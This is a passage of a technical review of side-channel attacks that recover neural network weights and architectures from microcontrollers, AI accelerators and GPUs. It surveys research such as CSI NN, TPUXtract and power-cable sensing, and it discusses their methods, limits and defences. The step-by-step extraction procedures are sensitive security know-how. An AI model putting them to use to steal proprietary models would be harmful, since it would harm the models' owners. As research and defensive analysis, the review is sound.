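Batina and colleagues recovered the weights by correlation analysis. Their perceptrons stored each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. An 8-bit chip writes a 32-bit product to memory in four pieces, and each piece produces a separate signal at a different time. The researchers tested candidate weights up to 5 in steps of 0.01. For each candidate, they predicted the Hamming weights and compared them with 1,000 traces. This gave the digits of the weight, and the same technique gave its sign and exponent.

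In one result, the wrong candidate 0.890625 had a higher correlation than the true weight of 0.89, because this version of the search tried only the seven leading binary digits after the point. The difference hardly matters for a neural network.

The attacker can also use the weights to find the layer boundaries. Suppose the attacker has recovered six neurons and wants to know whether the seventh belongs to the same layer. If it does, the chip multiplies its weights by the network's inputs. If it belongs to the next layer, the chip multiplies them by the outputs of the first six neurons, which the attacker can now calculate. The attacker runs the correlation analysis under both assumptions, and the wrong one gives a lower correlation because it predicts products that the chip never computed.

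After finishing one layer, the attacker repeats the procedure on the next and can reuse the same traces. Batina and colleagues conclude that the effort grows only in proportion to the network's size.

### Copies of whole networks

The attack required about twice as many traces on the Cortex-M3 as on the 8-bit chip, and collecting them took seconds. Batina and colleagues copied three larger networks from the Cortex-M3.

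| Network | Task | Original accuracy | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons | Classifying side-channel traces of a cipher | 60.9% | 60.87% |
| Perceptron, four hidden layers of 200 neurons | Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.16% | 98.15% |
| Convolutional network, seven layers | Recognising objects in small colour photos (CIFAR-10) | 78.47% | 78.11% |

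One inference on the first network took 9.8 milliseconds and produced about 4.6 million samples. That was too long to record comfortably at once, so the researchers measured two neighbouring layers at a time. They averaged ten runs for each trace and realigned the traces for every neuron.

The convolutional network ran on CMSIS-NN, ARM's library of neural network routines for its microcontrollers, with numbers stored as 8-bit integers. The attack needed around 50,000 traces to identify the correct weight when it targeted the full product, and 10,000 when the code shortened the product to 8 bits and the attack targeted that value. Max pooling was recognisable from its comparisons, whereas average pooling uses additions and a division. The paper's account of this experiment doesn't explain how an attacker would find the kernel size or stride.

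The copy of the digit recogniser classified one fewer of the 10,000 test images correctly than the original. Its weights were off by 0.0025 on average, which is also the average error from rounding to two decimal places. This is consistent with a search in steps of 0.01 that found the nearest candidate for nearly all of the network's roughly 279,000 weights.

Later researchers have been sceptical. Joud, Moëllic and colleagues (2022), in *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters*, point out that *CSI NN* never mentions recovering the biases, does not explain in detail how to get from one weight to a complete deep network, and was published without code. Qaiss and colleagues count *CSI NN* among the attacks that recovered only a few weights from small models, and they know of no attack that has extracted every layer of a trained network of realistic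 depth. The published traces are good evidence for the neuron counts and the recovery of single weights, but the evidence that whole networks were copied comes mostly from the accuracy figures.

### A faster chip in a closed package

Joud and colleagues experimented on a Cortex-M7, a high-end microcontroller with enough memory for a compact image classifier such as MobileNet. They did not open the chip's package. The chip's floating-point unit multiplies two numbers in a single clock cycle, while the chips in *CSI NN* needed a software routine for each floating-point multiplication. The researchers also wrote a version of ReLU that takes the same time for every input.

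With these changes the neurons no longer stood out. Joud and colleagues recorded a network with five layers and 64 weights, and judged reading the trace by eye hardly feasible. They therefore assumed that the attacker already knows the structure and can practise on an identical device to learn when each multiplication happens. Because the chip, package, arithmetic and activation code all differ from those in *CSI NN*, it is unclear from the comparison which change hid the pattern.

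Joud and colleagues could still recover the weights, and far more precisely than in *CSI NN*. Their search tests the exponent and the eight leading digits, keeps the best few candidates, then searches progressively narrower intervals around them. For a single multiplication, they made 150,000 recordings, averaged them in groups of 50, and recovered the weight 0.793281 with an error of about 0.00000004. In the five-layer network, they recovered all 64 weights with errors below 0.00001. However, that network was artificial, with positive weights and no biases.

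Real networks have negative weights, and ReLU makes their signs harder to recover. ReLU outputs are never negative, so in the next layer the product of a given weight and its input has the same sign in every trace. The sign bit then adds a constant to the signal, which does not affect the correlation. The attacker can look at the running total instead, which shrinks when a weight has the opposite sign to those before it. In simulations with little noise, this method recovered the correct sign for about 92% of the weights.

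Biases were harder to recover than weights. When a chip adds a small floating-point number to a large one, rounding removes most of the small number's digits. In another simulation, Joud and colleagues recovered 97% of the weights to within 0.001 but only 36% of the biases, counting only those with the correct sign. They left the problem to future work. A wrong bias also disrupts the recovery of the next layer's weights.

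### Reading a convolutional network from one trace

A year later, the same group returned to the Cortex-M7 to test how much of a network's structure is visible in an electromagnetic trace without correlation analysis (Joud, Moellic and colleagues, 2023, *Like an Open Book?*). They attacked perceptrons and convolutional networks running on CMSIS-NN. Simple pattern recognition was enough to recover the structure except in a few difficult cases, and they consider this attack much easier than recovering weights.

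The result seems to contradict their earlier conclusion about the same type of processor. But larger layers probably help, since a loop that repeats hundreds of times is easier to spot than the loop for a layer of two to five neurons. CMSIS-NN is also a public library, so an attacker can study the order of its operations.

The convolution from the first section, with 8 kernels of 3 × 3 and an output of 26 × 26, shows how this can work. Suppose the library computes all 8 kernels at one position of the image before moving to the next. The trace then contains 676 similar blocks, one for each position in the 26 × 26 output. If a finer pattern repeats 8 times inside each block, there are 8 kernels, and if each repetition lasts as long as 9 multiplications, the kernels are 3 × 3. A library that handles two positions at once would produce 338 blocks instead, so the attacker has to know the library's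 code to interpret the count.

The attacker can work out the stride from the counts and the input size, but not from the counts alone. A 28 × 28 pixel image with stride 1 would give the same counts as a 53 × 53 pixel image with stride 2. In deeper layers, the attacker knows the input size from the previous layer.

Joud and colleagues also relied on knowledge of how people design networks. Of the two look-alike layers in the first section, for example, the one with 8 kernels is more likely because few designers would choose 19. In their survey, Horváth and colleagues say that the attack, unlike *CSI NN*, needs no knowledge of the inputs, and that it recovers the types and number of layers.

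### Newer deployment tools

Developers now often use a tool to convert a trained network into code for a microcontroller. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes an attack on a Cortex-M7 running code from one such tool, X-Cube-AI. Electromagnetic emissions from the code's ReLU function reveal whether a neuron's sum is positive or negative. An attacker can search for inputs at which the sign changes, and each such input gives an equation for the weights. The attack needs only the predicted class from the network's normal output.

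The researchers copied a perceptron with 1.7 million parameters, and the copy gave the same answer as the original for 93.2% of inputs. Their copy of a shortened MobileNet did so for 88.4%. Both networks are much larger than the one with 64 weights, although the copies are less exact. The code ran without compiler optimisation, which may have made the leak easier to exploit.

Two studies of a defence that randomly skips some multiplications illustrate the conditions in current experiments. *MACPruning* (2025), which proposed the defence, used electromagnetic recordings of a Cortex-M4 running MobileNet-V2 at 168 MHz. The oscilloscope took 5 billion samples a second, or about 30 per clock cycle. *Double Strike* (2026), which attacks the defence, used a more realistic software chain. The researchers reduced the network's numbers to 8 bits, converted the network with TinyEngine and compiled it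 at a high optimisation level. But the protected layer had only five neurons, and the chip ran at 7.37 MHz, which makes each operation easier to isolate.

A network's predictions can leak as well. In *Cracking the AI Nut*, Wu, Wu and colleagues read them from the power consumption of an STM32F4, a common Cortex-M4 microcontroller.

### Why weak emissions are enough

All these attackers had physical access to the device and could run it as often as they liked. Averaging recordings of 50 runs on the same input reduces random noise by a factor of about seven. The close probe and one-at-a-time processing described in the previous section reduce it further.

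Compilers can keep a product inside the processor instead of writing it to memory, which removes one of the signals that Joud and colleagues used. They had switched off compiler optimisation so that every product went to memory. But the processor's registers leak information too. *Exploring Cortex M Microarchitectural Side Channel Information Leakage* identifies the registers that data passes through in the Cortex-M4 and Cortex-M7, and describes successful attacks on unprotected AES, the standard cipher, on both. The same registers handle the products of a neural network, although an attack on a cipher doesn't prove that one on a network would succeed.

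### What the software can hide

Hardware multiplication removes the long stretches that made individual multiplications visible on the 8-bit chip, and it also prevents some timing attacks. *Leaky Nets* (2021) describes attacks on microcontrollers without a floating-point unit, where the running times of multiplication and ReLU can reveal a network's parameters. Multiplications, additions and ReLU appear as distinct peaks in the paper's power traces.

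A constant-time ReLU stops the other half of that leak. The version by Joud and colleagues first checks whether the number is positive and turns the result into a mask of 32 ones or 32 zeros. It then combines the mask with the number bit by bit, which either leaves the number unchanged or sets it to zero. The processor executes the same instructions in both cases, and the running time varied by less than one clock cycle over thousands of runs.

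However, a constant running time doesn't necessarily hide which function the network uses. A sigmoid that always takes 190 microseconds is still easy to tell from a ReLU that always takes 6. To hide the function, a programmer has to make different functions take the same time. This is easier with 8-bit numbers, because an input has only 256 possible values and the program can look up the result in a table, which takes as long for sigmoid as for tanh. The attacker would then have to rely on the values themselves, which again requires correlation analysis.

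An optimised library can make individual neurons hard to see, but it still does a fixed amount of work for each layer, in an order that anyone can look up if the code is public. Randomising the order of operations may not hide the structure either. In *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025), the chip does the multiplications in a random order to protect the weights, but the power trace still shows the number of neurons in each layer.

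## What can be read from embedded AI accelerators?

A microcontroller does a network's multiplications mostly one at a time, so its traces can show single neurons and weights. An accelerator does many multiplications in the same clock cycle, and their signals overlap. For example, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay explain in *AI Attacks AI* that NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator design, sends the same input values to several arithmetic units at once, and each unit applies a different kernel to them. The smallest version has eight of these units. NVDLA also starts on new values before it has finished with the previous ones.

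Most commercial accelerators are less open. Google has not disclosed the internal design, instruction set or clock frequency of its Edge TPU, a chip for running neural networks in small devices. An attacker therefore can't study the order of operations in advance the way Joud and colleagues could with ARM's public library.

Some makers also encrypt the stored model or the accelerator's circuit design. Encryption stops someone from copying the files, but the chip has to decrypt the weights before it can multiply by them, and a probe picks up that arithmetic. Encryption also hides what the memory contains, but not when the chip reads it or from which addresses. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an attack that used memory access patterns to work out the structure and parameters of encrypted models.

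A network's structure remains fairly exposed because most accelerators still process one layer after another. Gupta and colleagues ran LeNet, a small digit recogniser, on an NVDLA accelerator built on an FPGA, with Linux running in the background. They trained neural networks to interpret the accelerator's power consumption and timing, and recovered properties such as the number of layers and the kernel sizes with more than 95% accuracy.

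### Recognising a known network or reconstructing a new one

An accuracy figure can refer to either of two different tasks. In the easier one, the attacker has a list of published networks, records the electromagnetic emissions of each, and picks the network whose recording best matches the victim's. Horváth and colleagues call this candidate model ranking and distinguish it from attacks that recover components, such as layer types, the number of layers and kernel sizes.

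Won and colleagues' attack on Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a USB accelerator, is of the first kind. They timed networks from two well-known families of image classifiers, ResNet and VGG, and used the times to tell which network the victim was running. Gupta and colleagues point out that this works only for known models.

Identifying one network from a list of 20 yields about 4 bits of information, whereas determining the settings of 28 layers, each with 5,528 equally likely possibilities, would yield about 350 bits.

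Many attackers train a classifier to recognise individual layers, so that they can identify combinations of layers they have never recorded. But a layer's trace also depends on the layers before it. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two small networks that have identical max-pooling layers. The convolution before the pooling layer has 8 kernels in one network and 32 in the other. With 32 kernels, the pooling layer has four times as many values to process, and its trace looks very different. A classifier trained in advance would therefore need examples of every layer after every possible combination of earlier layers.

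### Building the templates during the attack

Kurian and colleagues at North Carolina State University avoided this problem by making their templates during the attack, one layer at a time. They attacked an Edge TPU on Google's Coral Dev Board, a small computer for developers. The chip can do 4 trillion operations a second on about 2 watts.

The researchers first removed the fan and heat sink so that the probe could get closer to the chip. They then had to find its clock speed. The chip's emissions had a strong peak at 500 MHz. An earlier study had assumed that the chip has a grid of 64 by 64 multipliers, or 4,096. If each does a multiplication and an addition in every cycle, a 500 MHz clock gives 4.1 trillion operations a second, which agrees with Google's figure. The researchers mapped the 500 MHz signal across the chip's surface and placed the probe where the signal was strongest.

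The attacker first records one trace of the victim's network processing an input of known size. The attacker then builds a one-layer network for each possible combination of first-layer settings, runs them all on the chip and records a trace of each as a template. A program slides each template along the victim's trace and calculates Pearson's correlation coefficient at every position. Here the coefficient only measures how similar two traces look, whereas correlation analysis uses it to test guesses about data. The highest value identifies the first layer's settings and where that layer begins in the victim's trace.

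To identify the second layer, the attacker builds two-layer networks that all begin with the layer just identified, so that each candidate second layer receives an input of the right size. The attacker repeats this for each later layer until almost none of the victim's trace is left. In MobileNet V1, an image classifier for phones, the attack identified the first layer as a convolution with 8 kernels of 3 × 3 and stride 2. It identified the second as a depthwise convolution, which applies a separate kernel to each channel of its input.

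An attacker who can load other networks onto the chip can use it to produce reference traces, and so doesn't need to see the target network's output or know the chip's internal design. Keeping these secret therefore offers little protection.

### The search arithmetic

Kurian and colleagues list the settings that a layer can have:

| Layer type | Options | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 9 kernel counts, 6 kernel sizes, 2 strides, 2 kinds of padding, 2 activation functions | 432 |
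| Depthwise convolution | 6 kernel sizes, 2 strides, 2 kinds of padding, 2 activation functions | 48 |
| Pooling | 6 window sizes, 2 strides, 2 kinds of padding, maximum or average | 48 |
| Fully connected | 1,000 neuron counts, 5 activation functions | 5,000 |
| Total | | 5,528 |

Padding is a border of zeros that some layers add around their input.

An attacker who tried to match a whole network at once would have to consider every combination of layers. With 5,528 possibilities per layer, a network of N layers has 5,528ᴺ combinations, or about 6 × 10¹⁰⁴ for the 28 layers of MobileNet V1. Matching one layer at a time takes at most N × 5,528 templates, or 154,784 for the same network.

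Dark Reading's article *With 'TPUXtract,' Attackers Can Steal Orgs' AI Models* reverses the base and exponent in the formula for the size of the full search. It quotes Kurian as giving "N raised to K", where N is the number of layers and K is the number of settings. The correct formula is K to the power N. The reversed formula would give a single-layer network only one possible configuration.

The attack takes about 3 hours per layer, including 2.75 hours to make the templates at about 1.8 seconds each. At this speed, recording every combination of just two layers would take 1.7 years. The layer-by-layer attack needs three and a half days for MobileNet V1 and about a month for the largest network in the study, which has 242 layers. Dark Reading also quotes Kurian as saying that the group could recreate a network within a day, but at the published speed a day covers only eight layers. Kurian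 and colleagues suggest trying the most likely settings first to save time.

The published list is also too short for some of the networks Kurian and colleagues tested. It has no 1 × 1 kernels, which nearly half the layers of MobileNet V1 use, and it only includes kernel counts that are powers of two. They say the method works with any list of settings. They presumably used a longer one, since they report recovering MobileNet V1 without an error. Adding 1 × 1 kernels and every kernel count that is a multiple of 8, up to 2,048, would raise the total from 5,528 to 19,432. Making the templates would then take almost ten hours per layer, unless the attacker could rule out some settings beforehand.

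### What the 99.91% means

Kurian and colleagues tested 18 networks that Google offers for the Edge TPU. The networks classify images, detect or outline objects, or estimate people's poses. The attack recovered 14 of them without error, and on average it got 99.91% of a network's hyperparameters right. MobileNet V2, for example, has 308 hyperparameters, and the attack's only mistake was to infer 963 neurons instead of 965 in a fully connected layer. All 18 networks are public, but the attack did not choose from a list, so the result is evidence that it can reconstruct new designs.

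The figure leaves out part of the structure, however. In 17 of the 18 networks, some layers add or join the outputs of two earlier layers. Such a layer leaves a recognisable pattern in the trace, and one of its inputs comes from the layer just before it, but the trace doesn't show where the other comes from. For additions, the researchers found the source by setting the weights of earlier layers to zero, one layer at a time, and checking whether the signal got weaker. This method didn't work for layers that join their inputs. A real attacker would also have to tamper with the victim's network to use it, and Kurian and colleagues did not try to show how. For the accuracy test, they assumed that the attacker would guess these connections correctly. This is often realistic, because designers tend to repeat the same connection pattern throughout a network, but it makes the result less impressive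 for unusual designs.

An early mistake could also cause errors in recovering later layers. If the attacker gets the first layer's stride wrong, every later template starts from an input of the wrong size. Kurian and colleagues report that wrong predictions did not affect the layers that followed. But they made very few errors, and the one in MobileNet V2 was in the fully connected layer, which has no layers after it. A wrong activation function would also have little effect, since it doesn't change the size of the layer's output. These results are therefore weak evidence about what happens after a serious error near the start. The researchers suggest trying other settings whenever the best correlation is unusually low.

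The threat model also allows the attacker to replace the victim's network with test networks in the same set-up. A thief might instead have to make the templates on a second board of the same type, and the 99.91% result doesn't measure how well that would work.

The attack does not recover any weights, so Dark Reading overstates the result by saying that an attacker can recreate a model "in its entirety". The researchers disclosed the vulnerability to Google, which had supported the project through a grant programme.

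### Accelerators on FPGAs

Accelerators on FPGAs vary much more than mass-produced chips because anyone can put their own design on an FPGA. Attacks on them depend heavily on knowing the design, according to *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (2025). The paper's attack recovers the hardware settings of accelerators made with FINN, a tool that turns a network into a circuit with a separate part for each layer.

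Several early attacks targeted binarised networks, in which each weight is a single bit representing +1 or −1. In DeepEM (2020), Yu and colleagues used electromagnetic traces from an FPGA to find such a network's layers and their hyperparameters, without relying on a list of known networks. Kurian and colleagues note that Yu and colleagues assumed the hyperparameters lay in a limited range, and Gupta and colleagues note that the attack left several candidate networks.

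The DeepEM researchers also obtained weights. Once they knew the structure, they sent the victim carefully chosen inputs and trained a copy on its outputs, rather than reading the weights from the traces. According to *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026), this method requires the victim's full classification results, not just the predicted class, and the copy's accuracy differs from the original's.

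DeepEM attacked a custom accelerator that nobody else used. In *Extraction of Binarized Neural Network Architecture and Secret Parameters Using Side-Channel Information*, Ito, Homma and colleagues (2021) attacked more typical hardware, which they generated with GUINNESS, an open-source tool for binarised networks, and a commercial Xilinx tool. They could identify the network's layers from a single electromagnetic trace.

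Later work moved on to accelerators that can run many different networks. In *NNReArch*, Luo, Duan and colleagues (2022) studied the open-source Versatile Tensor Accelerator and worked out how its emissions change with a network's layer settings.

Xilinx, now part of AMD, sells the DPU, a ready-made accelerator for its FPGAs. Sharma's 2025 thesis, *Electromagnetic Side-Channel Analysis of Deep-Learning Architectures on Reconfigurable Edge Hardware*, describes SNATCH, an attack on the DPU. The attacker records the emissions of networks running on a clone of the victim's device, learns what the layers look like, and then identifies the victim's layers one by one. Sharma tested SNATCH on networks that were not in the training recordings and on traces from a different device. The second test matters because results from a single device can be too optimistic, as Choudary and Kuhn warned. Horváth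 and colleagues list a 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues among the attacks that only rank known candidates, but the 2025 thesis describes an attack that can handle new networks.

Gongye and colleagues attacked the same Xilinx product in a 2024 paper. Xilinx encrypts the accelerator's circuit design, so they first used side channels to find out how the hardware is organised. They then recovered the number of layers in a network, the layer types and the kernel sizes, again without a list of known networks. The reconstruction was less complete than the one on the Edge TPU. According to Kurian and colleagues, it did not include padding, strides, activation functions, or the hyperparameters of pooling and fully connected layers. But Gongye and colleagues also extracted some weights from the first two layers, which was not part of the Edge TPU attack.

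### How parallel multipliers hide the weights

Gongye and colleagues could extract weights only by setting all the inputs except one to zero, so that only one kernel weight affected the signal at a time. According to Brosch and colleagues, even a kernel with two channels was harder to attack, because the accelerator processes both channels at once.

Brosch and colleagues measured how quickly this kind of interference defeats correlation analysis. They built an array of arithmetic units on an FPGA and could choose how many ran at once. Every unit received the same input but had its own secret 8-bit weight, as in a fully connected layer. In each clock cycle, a unit multiplied its weight by the input and added the product to a running total. The researchers ran the chip at only 1 MHz to get clean measurements and recorded its total power consumption.

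Even a single unit was hard to attack. Targeting the first multiplication gave the wrong weight because loading the next input produced a stronger signal than the product did. The researchers then targeted the moment when the second product changed the running total, which meant guessing two weights together from 65,536 possible pairs. About 20,000 traces were enough to find the right pair. Its correlation was about 0.79, only slightly higher than the roughly 0.77 for the best wrong pair.

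With about eight units running, a wrong guess had the highest correlation, and the attack could not identify any of the true weights from 100,000 traces. Targeting the eighth multiplication instead of the second made no difference. In a noise-free simulation, the attack failed at about 15 units.

Collecting more traces would not fix the failure in the simulation. All the units multiply the same input, so their signals tend to rise and fall together. A wrong guess can then match the total signal better than the weight of any one unit does, and because this match isn't due to chance, it persists with more traces. More traces usually do overcome noise when the signals vary independently, as the earlier estimate for a GPU with 4,864 cores assumed. That estimate gave a large but finite number of traces.

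Predicting all the units together is no way out, because eight 8-bit weights have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations.

Units that process different inputs behave more like ordinary noise. Yoshida and colleagues extracted weights from a grid of nine such units on an FPGA by running several correlation analyses in sequence to reduce the interference. However, Gupta and colleagues note that the experiment used only the grid, not a complete accelerator, and relied on strong assumptions about the network. Results from commercial chips are weaker. Won and colleagues tried to extract the weights of a binarised network from the Neural Compute Stick through its electromagnetic field, but recovered only a few.

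The limit of about eight units applies to measurements of a whole chip's power consumption or electromagnetic field. A small probe can avoid this limit by recording only part of the chip. Brosch and colleagues estimate that on their FPGA the probe would have to pick up signals from four units or fewer. They caution that their results may not apply to designs that distribute inputs differently, as many large accelerators do. If the four-unit limit applied to the Edge TPU, the probe would have to isolate about a thousandth of its 4,096 multipliers.

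## What can a sensor placed on a GPU or its power cable reveal?

Maia and colleagues read a network's structure from the power cable of a desktop graphics card with a three-dollar magnetic sensor. This was possible because whole layers stand out in the current that the GPU draws. Their targets included ResNet-101, an image classifier with about 100 layers. Other researchers have held a probe over the chip of a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for devices used in the field. They obtained much finer timing but recovered fewer hyperparameters.

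### Recording the power cable

The sensor measures the magnetic field about 47,000 times a second. It can sit anywhere along the cable but must always face the same way, because turning it over reverses the sign of the signal. In a computer with several GPUs, Maia and colleagues could isolate one card's signal if its cable ran more than 7 mm from the others.

To take a recording, the attacker sends one batch of images through the network. The content of the images and the network's answers don't matter. The attacker needs to know the size of the images and, according to the published abstract by Maia and colleagues, how many are in the batch. A layer with 8 kernels that processes 64 images does as many multiplications as one with 16 kernels that processes 32, so the signal alone may not distinguish them. The attacker needs the batch size only to infer the hyperparameters, not to identify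 the types of layers.

The attacker also needs a GPU to practise on, preferably the same model as the target and running the same software. Maia and colleagues ran 500 networks on theirs, some with random designs and others from the VGG and ResNet families. PyTorch and TensorFlow, the standard tools for running networks, can log when each operation starts and ends, but the log and the sensor run on different clocks. To align the two records, the researchers made the GPU do a short burst of heavy work before each inference, which left a spike in the signal.

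### Labelling each moment of the trace

Maia and colleagues call a single operation a step. A layer can consist of several steps, such as a convolution, then batch normalisation (which rescales the results), then an activation function. The sharp drops in the signal mark the boundaries between steps.

A recurrent neural network, a type designed for sequences, labels every sample in the trace with a type of step. It processes 128 samples at a time, about 2.7 milliseconds of signal, both forwards and backwards. The surrounding samples help because some steps usually follow others, as pooling follows convolution. The program then applies a few simple rules to clean up the result, for example merging neighbouring steps of the same type and deleting any activation function that lasts longer than the convolution before it.

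On an NVIDIA Titan V, the classifier labelled 96.8% of the samples correctly. Convolutions make up three quarters of the samples, so labelling every sample "convolution" would score 75%. The classifier did much worse on short steps. It found only 51% of the sigmoid samples and 56% of the tanh samples, and its "average pooling" labels were right 37% of the time. Maia and colleagues attribute most such errors to steps that are close to the limit of what their sensor can resolve.

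A better measure is how many steps the attacker would have to add, remove or change to correct the recovered list. The test networks were separate from the practice networks, and most were random designs with 30 to 50 layers. The list was perfect for 40 of the 64 test networks. Across all 64, the number of corrections averaged 11.8% of the number of steps in the network, so the average for the 24 imperfect lists must have been about 31%.

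### Estimating the hyperparameters

The next stage uses a separate small neural network for each combination of layer type and hyperparameter, such as the kernel size of a convolution. Each network takes a summary of the signal during the layer's main step and the step after it. The attack divides each of these two segments into equal slices, and the summary contains the average signal in each slice and the duration of each segment. The second segment is useful because its length depends on the size of the layer's output. For instance, a ReLU after a convolution has to process every value the convolution produced.

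Maia and colleagues tested these networks on 1,804 convolutional layers. The networks estimated each layer's kernel size, stride, padding, input size and output size, with an accuracy of about 97% for each setting. If the errors were independent, all five settings would be right in only about 85% of layers, and a network with 30 such layers would have every setting right less than 1% of the time.

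### Making neighbouring layers agree

Many of these errors produce a network that could not run, which helps the attacker detect and correct them. Maia and colleagues do this with an integer program, which finds the best whole numbers that satisfy a set of rules. Their program minimizes the sum of the squared changes to the initial estimates.

The first rule is that the output size of each layer must equal the input size of the next. The input size of the first layer must also match the images that the attacker sent. Within a convolution, the settings have to satisfy

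output = ⌊(input + 2p − d(k − 1) − 1) / s⌋ + 1

where p is the padding, k the kernel size, s the stride, and d the dilation, which is the spacing between the kernel's entries and almost always 1. The brackets mean rounding down. Two further rules are that a convolution's output is never larger than its input and that kernel sizes are odd.

Suppose a network takes 32 × 32 pixel images and begins with two convolutions, both with stride 1 and dilation 1. The attacker's initial estimates are as follows.

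| Layer | Input size | Kernel size | Padding | Output size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 32 (known) | 5 | 0 | 29 |
| Second convolution | 27 | 3 | 0 | 26 |

The first layer's output is the second layer's input, so it can't be both 29 and 27. Under the formula, a kernel of size 5 reduces 32 to 28. A kernel of size 3 then reduces 28 to 26, which matches the last estimate in the table. The integer program therefore replaces both 29 and 27 with 28, and the sum of the squared changes is 2. No other solution does better, because an output of 29 or 27 would require an even kernel size.

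The method can't correct errors that are consistent with its rules. If the attacker estimated a kernel size of 3 for the first layer and successive sizes of 32, 30 and 28, all the rules would hold, and the program would change nothing even if the true kernel size were 5. Maia and colleagues don't report how many errors this stage corrects.

The rules also rely on assumptions that don't hold for every victim network. Some networks have even kernel sizes, and networks that generate images have layers with outputs larger than their inputs. Maia and colleagues suggest splitting image-generating networks into two halves with different rules, but they did not try it. They also kept the estimated stride and dilation fixed, because letting them vary would make the formula nonlinear and the problem much harder. With both fixed, standard software can easily solve problems with more than 1,000 hyperparameters.

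According to one paper, the earlier GPU attack closest to its own combined electromagnetic signals with eavesdropping on the memory bus and picked hyperparameters at random from preset lists.

### How close the copies came

Maia and colleagues checked the copies by training them from scratch on the same images as the originals. They tested seven classifiers of small colour photos (CIFAR-10), each reconstructed once from each of four cards: a Titan V, a Titan X, a GTX 1080 and a GTX 960. The original ResNet-101 classified 91.6% of test images correctly, and its four copies classified between 91.4% and 91.9% correctly. The copies of every network except AlexNet came within 1.7 percentage points of the original's accuracy.

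Similar accuracy is weak evidence that two networks have the same structure, though. In a separate experiment, the researchers changed two steps of AlexNet, and its accuracy fell only from 82.2% to about 81%. The four reconstructed copies of AlexNet were around 3.5 points more accurate than the original. Since the training data and number of training rounds were the same, the copies most likely had a somewhat different structure. They could still be useful to a thief, and Maia and colleagues also used their copies to prepare adversarial attacks on the originals.

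The signal also doesn't show how data flows between steps. ResNets contain shortcuts that carry a layer's output past the next few layers and add it back in. The classifier recognised these additions very well, but the trace doesn't show where a shortcut starts. Kurian and colleagues later met the same problem on the Edge TPU. An attacker who recognises a ResNet can fill in the shortcuts from the published design. Maia and colleagues say their method doesn't handle networks with complicated branches.

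### Other cards and smaller batches

Maia and colleagues trained their classifier on one GTX 1080 and tested it on another, in a computer with a different processor and memory. It labelled 94.5% of the samples correctly, close to its accuracy when trained and tested on the same card. Choudary and Kuhn's warning about testing on a single device therefore applies less to this attack than to most profiling attacks.

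Differences between GPU models were a bigger problem. The researchers tested each of six cards with two classifiers, one trained only on the other five cards and one trained on all six.

| Card under attack | Trained on the other five | Trained on all six |
|---|---|---|
| GTX 960 | 61.3% | 96.5% |
| GTX 1060 (MSI) | 77.4% | 88.6% |
| GTX 1070 (MSI) | 83.4% | 93.4% |
| GTX 1080 (MSI) | 87.1% | 91.7% |
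| GTX 1080 (EVGA) | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| GTX 1080 | 93.9% | 95.2% |

The last three rows don't test an unknown GPU model, because the other five cards always included two more GTX 1080s. For the three models that were new to the classifier, accuracy was between 61% and 83%. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's card can avoid most of this loss of accuracy by training the classifier on many GPU models. All of these tests used the same versions of the operating system, NVIDIA's software and the neural network tools. A software update can change the signal, so the attacker may also have to match the victim's versions.

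Batch size is a more serious limit. With a single image, the signal is weak and each step ends before the current settles. Maia and colleagues found that networks for ImageNet, a collection of larger photos, needed batches of roughly 64 to 96 images to give a clear signal. They acknowledge that their sensor would be useless against a system that processes one image at a time. A faster, more sensitive sensor should work with smaller batches, but they did not test this.

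### Counting layers and neurons on a Jetson Nano

Chmielewski and Weissbart (2021), in *On Reverse Engineering Neural Network Implementation on GPU*, studied a Jetson Nano, whose GPU has only 128 cores. They removed the heat sink and moved a probe over the chip to find the position with the clearest signal. For most experiments, their oscilloscope took a billion samples a second, about 21,000 times as many as the cable sensor. They ran a small image classifier in PyTorch under a full Linux system and read the traces by eye.

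Each layer appeared as a separate burst of activity. When the researchers added a fifth and then a sixth fully connected layer, the extra bursts were easy to count, even though repeated interruptions by Linux shifted the later layers in time.

The number of neurons was harder to determine. The GPU computes many neurons together, so the attacker can only measure how long the whole layer takes. Chmielewski and Weissbart varied a layer from 30 to 100 neurons and averaged 50 measurements for each size. The running time grew roughly linearly with the number of neurons, so an attacker could estimate that number but not detect a difference of one.

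The layer receives 400 values, so each extra neuron adds 400 multiplications. Shared among 128 cores at the chip's top speed of 900 MHz, these would ideally take about 3.5 nanoseconds. By comparison, the running time of even a simple step like ReLU varied by as much as a microsecond from one run to the next. If a layer is small enough for the cores to do all its multiplications at once, an extra neuron might not change the running time at all.

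Activation functions were easier to identify. The researchers timed 50 runs of each function on the 4,704 values that come out of the first convolution.

| Activation function | Shortest (µs) | Mean (µs) | Longest (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 33 | 33.5 | 34 |
| Tanh | 34 | 36.0 | 37 |
| Sigmoid | 41 | 43.3 | 46 |
| Softmax | 123 | 124.5 | 127 |

On the 8-bit microcontroller in *CSI NN*, a sigmoid took about thirty times as long as a ReLU, but on the GPU it took only 1.3 times as long, probably because the GPU spends most of the time starting the operation and moving the data. But each function's time hardly varied on the GPU, so the times for tanh and sigmoid, which overlapped on the microcontroller, were distinct. To tell functions apart, the attacker has to know how many values the function processes, since a sigmoid on a smaller layer could take as long as a ReLU on a larger one.

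Chmielewski and Weissbart assume an attacker who owns a legal copy of the device and controls the inputs, but knows nothing about the code. The attack needs a few dozen traces. According to the original papers, the input values don't matter for either this attack or the one on the power cable, although a survey of physical attacks by Horváth and colleagues lists both as requiring the dimensions and values of the inputs. Chmielewski and Weissbart's program switched a pin on the board to mark the start and end of each inference, an advantage that a thief might lack. They left the hyperparameters of convolutions, such as kernel size, to future work.

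### Telling 15 networks apart

Three years later, in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) tried to recognise entire networks on the same board. They used 15 well-known image classifiers with 2.5 million to 43.3 million parameters. The networks ran on TensorRT, NVIDIA's tool for fast inference, which merges some layers and picks the quickest code for each.

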